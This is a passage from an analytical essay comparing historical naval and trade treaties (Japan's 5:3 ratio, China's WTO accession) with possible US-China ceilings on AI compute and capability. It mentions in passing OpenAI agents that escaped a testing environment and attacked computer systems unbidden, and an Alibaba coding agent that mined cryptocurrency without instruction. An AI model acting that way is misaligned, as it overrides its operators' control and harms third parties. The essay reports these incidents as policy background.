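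Vice Admiral Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval adviser, also argued that a great power had a right to equal armaments whether or not it built them. That claim was much easier to explain to civilians than the calculation. A quip of the time was that 5:5:3 sounded to the Japanese like "Rolls-Royce, Rolls-Royce, Ford".

Japan appears in Chinese textbooks as an aggressor, but it had its own history of foreign coercion. Western governments imposed unequal treaties on it in the 1850s, and it did not regain full control of its tariffs until 1911. In 1895 Russia, Germany and France made it hand back territory it had just taken from China. At the Paris peace conference of 1919, Japan failed to get a clause on racial equality into the League of Nations covenant. Some of the resentment arose only after the 1922 naval treaty set its ratio, because the US Congress barred Japanese immigrants in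 1924.

With battleships limited, the navies competed in cruisers instead, and in 1930 they met in London to limit those too. Japan again asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage. It got 69.75 per cent across the smaller classes of ship combined, and equality in submarines, but only about 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. However, the United States agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers, which would keep Japan above 70 per cent in that class until the treaty was about to expire.

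Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the terms over the objection of Katō Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff. Voters had just given Hamaguchi's party 273 of the 466 seats in the lower house, and he planned to use some of the savings for tax cuts. The defeated opposition party, the Seiyūkai, took up the navy's complaint and turned a dispute over a few cruisers into a constitutional test of loyalty to the emperor. It argued that the emperor commanded the armed forces, so a cabinet that overruled his naval staff had usurped his authority.

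Hamaguchi got the treaty ratified that October. On 14 November a young ultranationalist, Sagoya Tomeo, shot him at Tokyo Station, and Hamaguchi died of his wounds the following August. By some accounts Sagoya told the police that Hamaguchi had violated the emperor's right of command but could not explain what that meant. The country was also in a deep depression, for which many people blamed the government. In 1932 naval officers who resented the London treaty killed another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, who had led the Seiyūkai party when it attacked the treaty.

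Surveys of average opinion would have missed this kind of political risk from making concessions. Hamaguchi had won over the voters, but the danger came from officers, a rival party and a few armed men, which is broadly consistent with Weeks's argument about elites.

In 1933 and 1934 Japan's navy minister pushed out many of the admirals who had supported the treaties. When talks resumed in London in October 1934, Japan proposed a single upper limit for all the main navies. Britain and the United States refused, and on 29 December Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

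### Whether strategy ended the treaty

Anyone could have invoked the insult from 1922, yet Japan stayed in the treaty for twelve more years. The changes in the 1930s were mostly strategic. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, and the United States refused to recognise the conquest. The United States had let its navy fall well below its treaty allowance, while Japan had built close to its own, so for years the balance at sea favoured Japan more than 5:3 did. In March 1934 Congress authorised building up to the limit, which would have brought the actual ratio to 5:3. That autumn the Japanese naval staff asked designers for a battleship so large that the Americans could not match it with a ship able to pass through the Panama Canal. Japan had to leave the treaty to build such ships, whether or not anyone felt insulted.

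But leaving was poor strategy, for a reason Katō Tomosaburō had explained in 1921. The ratio limited the United States more than Japan, because the Americans could afford a much larger navy. After Congress voted for a huge expansion in 1940, Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of the American one to about 30 per cent by 1944. Naval officers who hoped that the Americans would not bother to build might have made the mistake of leaving anyway.

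Strategy therefore explains the date of the withdrawal better than the insult does. The insult had probably already made it dangerous to defend the treaty in public, so that few people in authority were left to make Katō's argument in 1934.

### Three ceilings and the compute gap

A single limit for everyone, Japan's opening position in 1934, is the obvious remedy for a humiliating ratio. Whether a stronger country would accept one depends on the size of its lead. ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) puts China's computing power at about one-seventh of America's. Suppose country A has 700 units of compute and country B has 100. The table compares a freeze at present levels, a cap in the old 5:3 ratio and a common cap at A's present level.

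| Ceiling | A's limit | B's limit | Growth open to B | Final gap | Wording of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 700 | 100 | None | 7 to 1 | Same rule for both |
| 5:3 cap | 700 | 420 | 4.2 times | 1.7 to 1 | A lower number for B |
| Common cap | 700 | 700 | 7 times | None | Same number for both |

The freeze's wording treats both countries alike, but it is the worst of the three options for B. The 5:3 cap is far better for B, but it formally ranks B second in an international agreement. The common cap gives B equality and room to grow, but requires A to stop advancing while its rival catches up.

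The 5:3 cap would also not constrain B at first. If B's stock doubled every year, it would reach 420 after just over two years and 700 after nearly three. For the first two years, B would grow as fast under either cap as with no agreement, and only A would be giving anything up. If A would otherwise have doubled its stock every year too, it would have had 2,800 units after two years instead of 700. Katō Tomosaburō made the same argument about the naval ratio.

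The decision rule used earlier shows how a leader could still choose the worse deal. In this example, the weight of memory (h = 15) and the chance of publicity (p = 0.8) are the same as before, and having no deal is worth 2. The 5:3 cap is worth 9 to B's leader but looks quite unequal (d = 0.6), while the freeze is worth only 5 but looks almost even (d = 0.2).

- The 5:3 cap has a concession cost of 7.2 and a net value of 1.8, so the leader refuses it.
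- The freeze has a concession cost of 2.4 and a net value of 2.6, so the leader accepts it.

The numbers are invented, and d depends on more than the wording. If B's newspapers explained that the freeze preserved a 7:1 lead, d might rise to 0.5 and the leader would refuse the freeze too.

How bad the freeze is for B also depends on how the gap would change without it. The Decoder reported that an Anthropic policy paper cited an analysis forecasting that Huawei would supply only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's output is only part of China's compute, but if the overall gap did widen, a freeze at 7:1 would leave B closer to A than no agreement would. Beijing would have to believe the forecast to see the freeze that way, and the forecast was cited by an American company that supports export controls and wants the gap kept open.

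### Amodei's slowdown and the charge of a ploy

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), an essay calling on the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had that summer attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democracies agree limits on the speed of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting", and argued that it could allow time for safety work without giving up the American lead.

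The essay also called on Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*), and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Together, these requests differ from all three ceilings in the table. A would slow by choice and B would sign nothing, but B's supply of compute would shrink. Suppose that A's growth fell from doubling every year to 50 per cent, while tighter controls held B to 10 per cent. After two years A would have 1,575 units and B 121, a gap of 13 to 1, which would leave China further behind than the race did.

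Chinese state media made this point within two days, in stronger language. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its true agenda was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). In a companion article, People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an expert called Amodei's language "hostile" and "groundless". Liu Shaoshan, a director at the Shenzhen Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, suggested that Anthropic wanted protection from Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Researchers at Fudan University had already examined Anthropic's earlier policy proposals for the commercial and political interests behind them.

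Some Americans, whose country had no century of humiliation to remember, were suspicious too. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) notes that the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya also doubted that Amodei's motive was safety, and that The Atlantic presented Amodei's warnings as a way to stay dominant in the market. Anthropic was also open about wanting to keep China behind. In May it had written that democracies must lead in AI, and that their task was largely to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

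The charge of a ploy doesn't explain why Amodei also wants limits on American developers. A company that wanted only to hold China back could have asked for the chip controls alone. Amodei also committed Anthropic to the outside evaluators before any rival had agreed to do the same. He argues that the two policies belong together because Americans can slow down only if they have a lead to give up, so controls on China make restraint at home possible. Seen from Beijing, this reasoning makes American safety depend on Chinese weakness. A government could therefore believe that Amodei was wholly sincere and still refuse to help.

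In November, Amodei (2026) kept the two policies together in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, restating the third step of his plan as working with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also supported three chip bills, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The Chip Security bill prompted China's complaint about tracking.

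The US government also rejected the slowdown. On 14 September President Trump said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers. "We're leading China in AI", he said, and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". A Chinese leader could quote him to justify refusing a ceiling. The United States was ahead in AI and was the first government to turn down a slowdown in 2026, and it had no memory of foreign coercion that could explain the decision.

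### Choosing what to limit

Governments could limit the compute that goes into any one model instead of a country's total compute, but that would no longer catch the strongest systems. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that training most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. By a rough calculation, about 30,000 Nvidia H200 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed would finish a run of that size in a little over three months. In July, Beijing had cleared its companies to buy several times that many chips.

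The compute gap between the two countries is therefore a poor guide to who could build a dangerous model, although total compute still determines how many experiments a country can run and how many users it can serve. Developers also keep getting more from each chip. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who for that reason thought a measure of the model itself was a better basis for limits than compute alone.

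OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the measure. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its "loss" is a score for how badly it does so. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, meaning the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Better models have lower perplexity, so a ceiling on ability would be a floor on perplexity. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reported the idea as a way to coordinate a slowdown, at a time when a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and news of AI speeding up AI research had alarmed many people in the industry.

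On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, went further, calling in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. Because the limit would be defined relative to people, it would be the same in Shenzhen as in San Francisco, and it would not name any country or assign any country a share.

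That makes it a common cap, with the same effect on the leading country. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's figures. They include three unreleased models, the latest of which scored well above the best Claude model on sale. Anthropic would already be above a ceiling set at the level of the best public model, while Chinese developers would still have room beneath it. Outsiders could not have worked this out in October, because they did not know how far ahead the unreleased models were.

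Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but found three faults with using loss as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, developers could easily game it, and it would push them towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that the score does not cover. The last fault repeats the cruiser problem, in which navies that could not build more battleships put their money into the largest cruisers the treaty allowed, and needed another conference to limit those.

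Perplexity also poses a problem for an agreement with China because its score depends on the text the model has to predict. Someone would have to choose that text, decide how much of it was in Chinese, and judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough for the next step. So far the proposals, measurements and criticisms have come mostly from two American companies. Even a ceiling without a ratio could therefore draw the familiar Chinese complaint about who writes the rules.

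### Chinese views of a shared danger

Not all Chinese officials and scholars treat talk of safety as a pretext. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, told state media in 2026 that models should not be allowed to improve themselves continuously without human involvement. Kaplan wrote almost the same sentence, that developers must avoid self-improvement without human oversight. In September a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI's agents escaped from their testing environment. China has had scares of its own, including an Alibaba coding agent that mined cryptocurrency without being told to. Even the Global Times, in its editorial against Amodei, argued that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

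Others see America as the danger. Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, wrote the day after Amodei's essay appeared that "hostile forces" were using AI to spread political rumours and that "certain countries" could now mass-produce cyber weapons. ChinaTechNews reports a wider worry in Beijing that safety talks are a pretext for preserving the American lead. It adds that China has long avoided bilateral negotiations in fields where it thinks it is behind. On that reasoning, the time to offer a ceiling is after China has caught up. One adviser to the Chinese government thought this was starting to happen. He suggested that, after a run of strong Chinese models since April, Beijing might no longer insist on looser chip controls before discussing AI at all.

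Memory does come into these arguments, though not always memory of the Opium War. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist describes telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Arms control did not cause the Soviet collapse, but Chinese officials have studied that collapse closely, and someone with it in mind could see a ceiling as the start of a decline. The remark comes from one conversation with an unnamed person.

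Americans disagree about how to deal with China's fear of coming second. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that Beijing will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Japan's history gives this some support, since Tokyo signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 partly because it would have lost a building race. But a threat that improved the terms might also make them less popular in China, as in Quek and Johnston's experiment. It also matters whether the inferior position is permanent. The Washington treaty had an exit clause, which Japan later used, and Iran's enrichment limits had end dates, so both governments could tell their critics that the inferior position was temporary.

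The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that talks on pacing need mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. A limit on self-improving systems easily meets that condition, because Xue Lan and Kaplan each want one for their own reasons. But the limit would be hard to check, because an inspector would have to see how a company does its research.

Americans have their own version of the pretext worry. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain that a leading country may refuse to cooperate because safety research can also make models more capable, and a rival might gain more from it. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them both safer and more useful. Bucknall and colleagues judge research on verifying agreements to be among the safer areas for rivals to work on together.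 Neither government would have to accept a numerical limit before starting this research, and every ceiling in the table would depend on it.

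## Unequal terms that China has accepted

China has not signed any limit on AI, but it has signed trade agreements that bound it more tightly than its partners, so the memory of foreign coercion does not rule out all unequal terms. The largest of these agreements dates from 2001, when China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules for most world trade. Jiang Zemin led the Party then, as he had in 1991, when he told the education ministry to teach modern Chinese history at every level.

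### The price of joining the WTO

Other countries that joined the WTO in those years signed a standard protocol of two pages at most. China's was 11 pages long, with nine annexes and 143 paragraphs from the negotiators' report (Qin, 2003, *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the World Trade Organization Legal System*). The full text is in the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001).

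One provision concerned dumping, which usually means selling goods abroad for less than at home. A government that finds dumping can add a duty to make up the difference. The protocol let other members ignore Chinese prices and costs when checking for dumping, unless producers could "clearly show" that their industry worked under market conditions. Suppose a Chinese bicycle sold for $50 both at home and abroad. Investigators could calculate from Indian costs that it should have sold for $80 at home, and so find $30 of dumping. China accepted this "non-market economy" treatment for 15 years.

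For 12 years after China joined the WTO, other members could restrict a Chinese product if imports of it were rising quickly and hurting local producers, and 60 days of consultations had failed. This safeguard covered only China and required only "material" injury, whereas ordinary WTO safeguards cover imports from every country and require "serious" injury. WTO committees also reviewed China's compliance every year for eight years, with a final review in the tenth.

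Some of the terms, such as special rules on Chinese subsidies, were permanent. China also had to translate all its trade laws and regulations into English, French or Spanish within 90 days of enforcing them. Qin thought this deadline might be impossible to meet, and American officials reported in 2002 that China was already behind. Some WTO members had earlier warned against creating two classes of member, which was also India's complaint about the nuclear treaty.

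China's economic system explains part of this treatment. Poland, Romania and Hungary had accepted special rules when they joined the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), as planned economies, and Vietnam accepted non-market treatment in 2007. But none of the 15 other governments that had joined the WTO since 1995 signed anything like China's protocol.

### How Jiang and Zhu defended the terms

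Jiang had insisted since 1993 that China would join only as a developing country, and only if its rights and obligations balanced. The final terms were hard to call balanced, but their preamble stated that China was an original member of GATT in 1947. Beijing could therefore describe its entry as a return to a system it had helped to found, although China's government in 1947 was the Nationalist one that the Communists later overthrew.

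Premier Zhu Rongji argued that foreign competition would make the Chinese economy healthier. Jiang and Zhu were closing or restructuring many state-owned companies, and rules agreed with foreigners helped them overcome resistance from ministries and provinces. WTO membership also ended the yearly process in which the US president had to renew China's normal trade status and Congress could debate whether China deserved it.

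The deal nearly failed after its terms became public. In April 1999 Zhu went to Washington with large concessions, but President Clinton declined to sign. American trade officials then published a list of what Zhu had offered. Critics in China accused Zhu of selling out the country, and some called the list a new version of the Twenty-One Demands, which Japan had pressed on China in 1915. A month later American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Beijing suspended the talks. The two governments still reached an agreement that November, which included the special safeguard and the 15 years of non-market treatment.

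China's acceptance of these terms is strong evidence that the memory is not an absolute bar. The concessions were public, critics had already compared them to a famous humiliation, and crowds had just attacked the American embassy. Jiang and Zhu could sign because membership was so valuable and because refusing would not have spared China the worst of the terms. American law already treated China as a non-market economy, so the value of no deal (V0 in the decision rule set out earlier) was low. The gains also turned out to be large. China was the sixth-largest trading nation in 2001 and the largest exporter of goods by 2009.

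Chinese authors have since described the terms as a sacrifice. *20 Years On*, a Chinese account of the country's role in world trade, calls the conditions broad, deep and demanding. The scholar Pan argues that the discriminatory terms held back China's foreign trade and violated the WTO's own principle of non-discrimination. Unlike the complaint about 1842, Pan's complaint concerns terms that China chose to accept.

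### What the time limits were worth

The special safeguard ended on schedule in December 2013. President George W. Bush had rejected every request to use it that reached him. President Obama used it once, in 2009, to put a 35 per cent tariff on Chinese tyres, and China challenged the tariff at the WTO and lost. The yearly reviews also stopped as promised.

Non-market treatment did not end as clearly. The protocol provides that one subparagraph "shall expire" after 15 years, but it does not say that every country must then treat China as a market economy. Beijing expected that result in December 2016, although *Interpreting Paragraph 15 of China's Protocol of Accession* had already argued that the text did not guarantee it. The United States and the European Union kept their special methods, and China brought a case against the EU the day after the 15 years ended. China suspended the case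 in 2019, and it lapsed a year later without a published ruling.

A Chinese negotiator who remembers this will look closely at the end date in an AI agreement. If a compute cap for China expired after ten years but the agreement left open whether export controls would end too, Beijing could again face unequal terms after the date they were supposed to end.

### Dignity and the January 2020 trade deal

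By the spring of 2019, Chinese and American negotiators had a draft agreement of nearly 150 pages to end the trade war. At the start of May, Beijing sent it back with heavy cuts, removing promises to change Chinese laws on issues such as intellectual property and forced technology transfer. A week later, President Trump raised the tariff on $200 billion of Chinese goods from 10 to 25 per cent.

Vice-Premier Liu He, who led the Chinese team, then gave Chinese reporters three conditions for a deal. The United States had to remove all its extra tariffs, the purchases it wanted from China had to be realistic, and the text had to be balanced because, he said, every country has its dignity. Chinese internet users compared the American demands with the unequal treaties, and some compared Liu with Li Hongzhang, the Qing official who signed the 1895 treaty that gave Taiwan to Japan. Censors decide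 which posts stay up, so these comparisons are evidence of what the government tolerated as well as what people thought.

Liu signed a deal at the White House on 15 January 2020. The United States cancelled a planned round of tariffs and halved another, but kept its 25 per cent tariffs on about $250 billion of goods. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at the 2017 rate, and the United States made no matching promise.

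Liu did best on the wording. Many of the intellectual property articles set out what China had to do, then added a US affirmation that existing American measures gave equivalent treatment. The United States changed nothing, but the text presented a common standard. Washington had wanted to punish Chinese breaches without facing retaliation. The final text let either government punish the other after consultations, and a government that thought the punishment unjustified could only leave the agreement. Although this clause applied to both sides, Washington was far more likely to use it because China had made most of the promises.

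The January agreement treated China with more dignity than the May terms, but it was also shorter and left subsidies and state-owned companies for later talks. American tariffs had spread, which made having no deal worse for China. Yue's respondents gave economic losses more weight as the trade war went on, so the public may have been readier to accept a compromise. The wording probably helped, but nobody can tell whether Beijing would have refused to promise the same purchases in plainer language.

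Trump celebrated the signing as a correction of past wrongs, the kind of remark that Quek and Koo found could undo Beijing's efforts to present a retreat as a win. Beijing went ahead anyway. Eight days after the signing, it closed off Wuhan to contain COVID-19, which gave the public more urgent worries. The economist Chad Bown later calculated that China had bought less than 60 per cent of the total it promised, and none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall, but the case also shows that a government can sign lopsided terms and then fail to carry them out, which an AI agreement would have to guard against.

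### "Never kneel" and the truce of 2025

In April 2025 Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent, and China answered with 125 per cent. On 29 April the Chinese foreign ministry published a video called "Never Kneel Down!", which warned that bowing to a bully was like drinking poison to quench thirst. As evidence, it cited Washington's past pressure on Japan's Toshiba and France's Alstom.

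Thirteen days later the two governments announced a truce in Geneva. Each cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days, leaving the American rate at 30 per cent and the Chinese rate at 10 per cent. Beijing had stressed that the meeting took place at Washington's request, which Trump disputed. The governments have since renewed the truce several times.

The ministry's public vow in the video not to submit seems to have created little audience cost, because the ministry never defined kneeling and a truce with equal cuts did not look like it. Weiss and Dafoe found that Chinese respondents approved of vague threats that the government never carried out, and this vow was vaguer than most threats. The truce is weaker evidence than the WTO terms that China will accept inequality, because Washington was retreating too. It mainly shows that talk of humiliation does not rule out compromise,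 since officials had invoked humiliation in the strongest terms two weeks earlier.

### What the two governments have agreed on AI

Chinese and American officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Washington called them "candid and constructive", and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. At that time, Chinese leaders made wider cooperation depend on access to technology. Jamestown Foundation's *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI's Future* quotes Premier Li Qiang as insisting in January 2024 that technology controls must not become a means to contain other countries.

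Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. It put the same duty on each side and required neither to give anything up, because neither said it wanted a machine to decide. It did not provide for any checks, and it left open how far AI could shape the warnings and advice that the humans receive.

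The talks then stopped. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue. Washington was at least partly responsible. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found it uninterested. Alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model led Trump and Xi to agree in Beijing in May 2026 to resume the talks.

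The two governments described the purpose of the new dialogue differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, while Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of human progress and common welfare, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. China's promises to buy American goods were much more concrete. New Kerala's *White House Reveals Major US-China Trade and Iran Accords, Omits Taiwan* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, along with $17 billion a year of farm goods.

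Officials held the first session in New York that September, as part of trade talks. Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told reporters that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda, according to Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026). China therefore talked about AI safety while the controls it had objected to in 2024 stayed in place. Three weeks earlier, the Yuyuan Tantian account had set conditions for "substantive" discussion, and Washington had not met them. Either Beijing did not consider this session substantive, or the conditions were a starting position for negotiation.

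Chinese commentators helped make the talks look like no concession. Asia Times (2026) reported their claim that Washington asked for the dialogue because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. China's commerce ministry said the whole round of trade talks followed the principles of "mutual respect, peaceful coexistence, and win-win cooperation" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

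After Xi's state visit that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The dialogue will cover the technology's risks and benefits, with another round due in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's announcement used "AI". Berkowitz also noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

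The channel's formal terms are the same for both countries, but they could require more of the United States, since the best-known escape of 2026 involved OpenAI's agents. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, could present his country as the rescuer. He pointed out that a Chinese open model had helped to stop the agents' attack, and called on the two countries to "jointly install guardrails and brakes" (*China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026)).

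The leaders went slightly further in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of the minimum. In the Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to always remain under human control and for relations based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". That account does not mention minimum guardrails.

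The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement, that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. In the same interview he urged American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the pledge will work.

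| Agreement | Common ground in both accounts | In the American account only | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Nothing important | How to check it |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | A protocol to keep models from non-state actors | Agenda and results |
| Washington, September 2026 | Continuing dialogue and an incident channel | The term "super intelligence" | Which incidents to report, and how |
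| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human control of AI, in general terms | "Minimum guardrails" and a human role in major military action | Definitions, checks and penalties |

None of these agreements sets a numerical limit, allows inspections or provides for penalties. In the decision rule, they have almost no inequality (d), so the concession cost is close to zero however strong the memory of coercion is. They show that Beijing will discuss AI with a rival that restricts its access to chips, but not whether it would accept a lower ceiling or a tracker. The memory does not explain why the agreements are so weak, because Washington was at least as unwilling as Beijing to be bound. Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation of the technology.

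### The features that made terms acceptable

Six features recur in the agreements China has signed, and each can be linked to a term in the decision rule. In the rule's first example, a leader refuses a deal worth 10 because the concession cost of 7.2 reduces its value to 2.8, while having no deal is worth 4. The decision would be reversed by raising the deal's value (V) to 11.2, cutting the chance of publicity (p) from 0.8 to two-thirds, or cutting the apparent inequality (d) from 0.6 to 0.5. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how several small improvements can substitute for one large concession.

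| Feature | Effect in the rule | Where it helped | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual wording | Lowers d | American affirmations in the 2020 trade deal | China did not make the extra purchases |
| A prize large enough to show | Raises V | WTO membership | Trump's tariffs took back part of the access |
| An international body as host | Lowers d | The WTO | China refused the World Health Organization's plan in 2021 |
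| A time limit | Lowers d and may raise V | The special safeguard ended in 2013 | Non-market treatment outlasted 2016 |
| Low visibility | Lowers p | American checks on Chinese buyers of sensitive goods | The list of concessions published in 1999 |
| No boasting by the other side | Lowers p and d | Hard to observe | Trump boasted in 2020, and China signed anyway |

A concrete benefit is the condition most consistently present when China has accepted unequal terms. China opened its market in 2001 partly to secure predictable access to others. In 2020 it got relief from further tariffs, and the 2022 audit agreement kept Chinese companies listed in New York. Leaders in India and Iran could also point to a benefit, nuclear fuel for India and the lifting of sanctions for Iran. On AI, Washington has so far kept the most obvious benefit, access to better chips, out of the discussion. It also matters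 whether the benefit lasts. Trump's tariffs from 2018 gave Chinese officials a new example of an American promise that did not hold.

Mutual wording is easier for the other side to grant, and it is the change Liu asked for in the name of dignity, but it can hide a disagreement. Both leaders can accept "minimum guardrails" partly because neither has defined it, and a Chinese official might call a later American definition a new demand. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes relations based on "fairness and reciprocity", while Xi's formula in November began with "respect". Reciprocity can justify equal inspections, but an American official could also use the word to justify tariffs.

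An international body helped China to enter the WTO, where more than 140 governments approved the terms, but the suspicion remained that a few powerful members had written them. China made the trade deals of 2020 and 2025 without such a body. An international body is therefore not necessary for China to accept unequal terms, nor is it enough to remove suspicion of them. However, Quek and Johnston's experiment suggests that the public would more easily forgive a concession made to one.

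Low visibility has worked for technical arrangements that few people follow, such as the checks on Chinese buyers, but the other side can end it overnight by publishing the terms. This happened to Zhu in 1999, and it hurt him politically before there was any deal. The democracies in an AI agreement would probably also have to explain its terms to their legislatures.

Of all the features of a deal, negotiators can rely least on Washington's silence. American presidents have to sell agreements at home too, and the White House promoted Trump's interview from Shenzhen as a "message of American resurgence" in *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026). Beijing has tolerated such boasts when the deal was valuable or the terms looked even. The H20 sale met neither condition, so Lutnick's remark may have mattered more.

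These features come mostly from deals that succeeded, so they may seem to matter more than they do. The same is true of the inspections China has allowed. The 2019 breakdown is the closest comparison, because the same governments returned to the same subject within months, but the tariffs, the scope and the wording all changed together, so it is hard to tell which change mattered.
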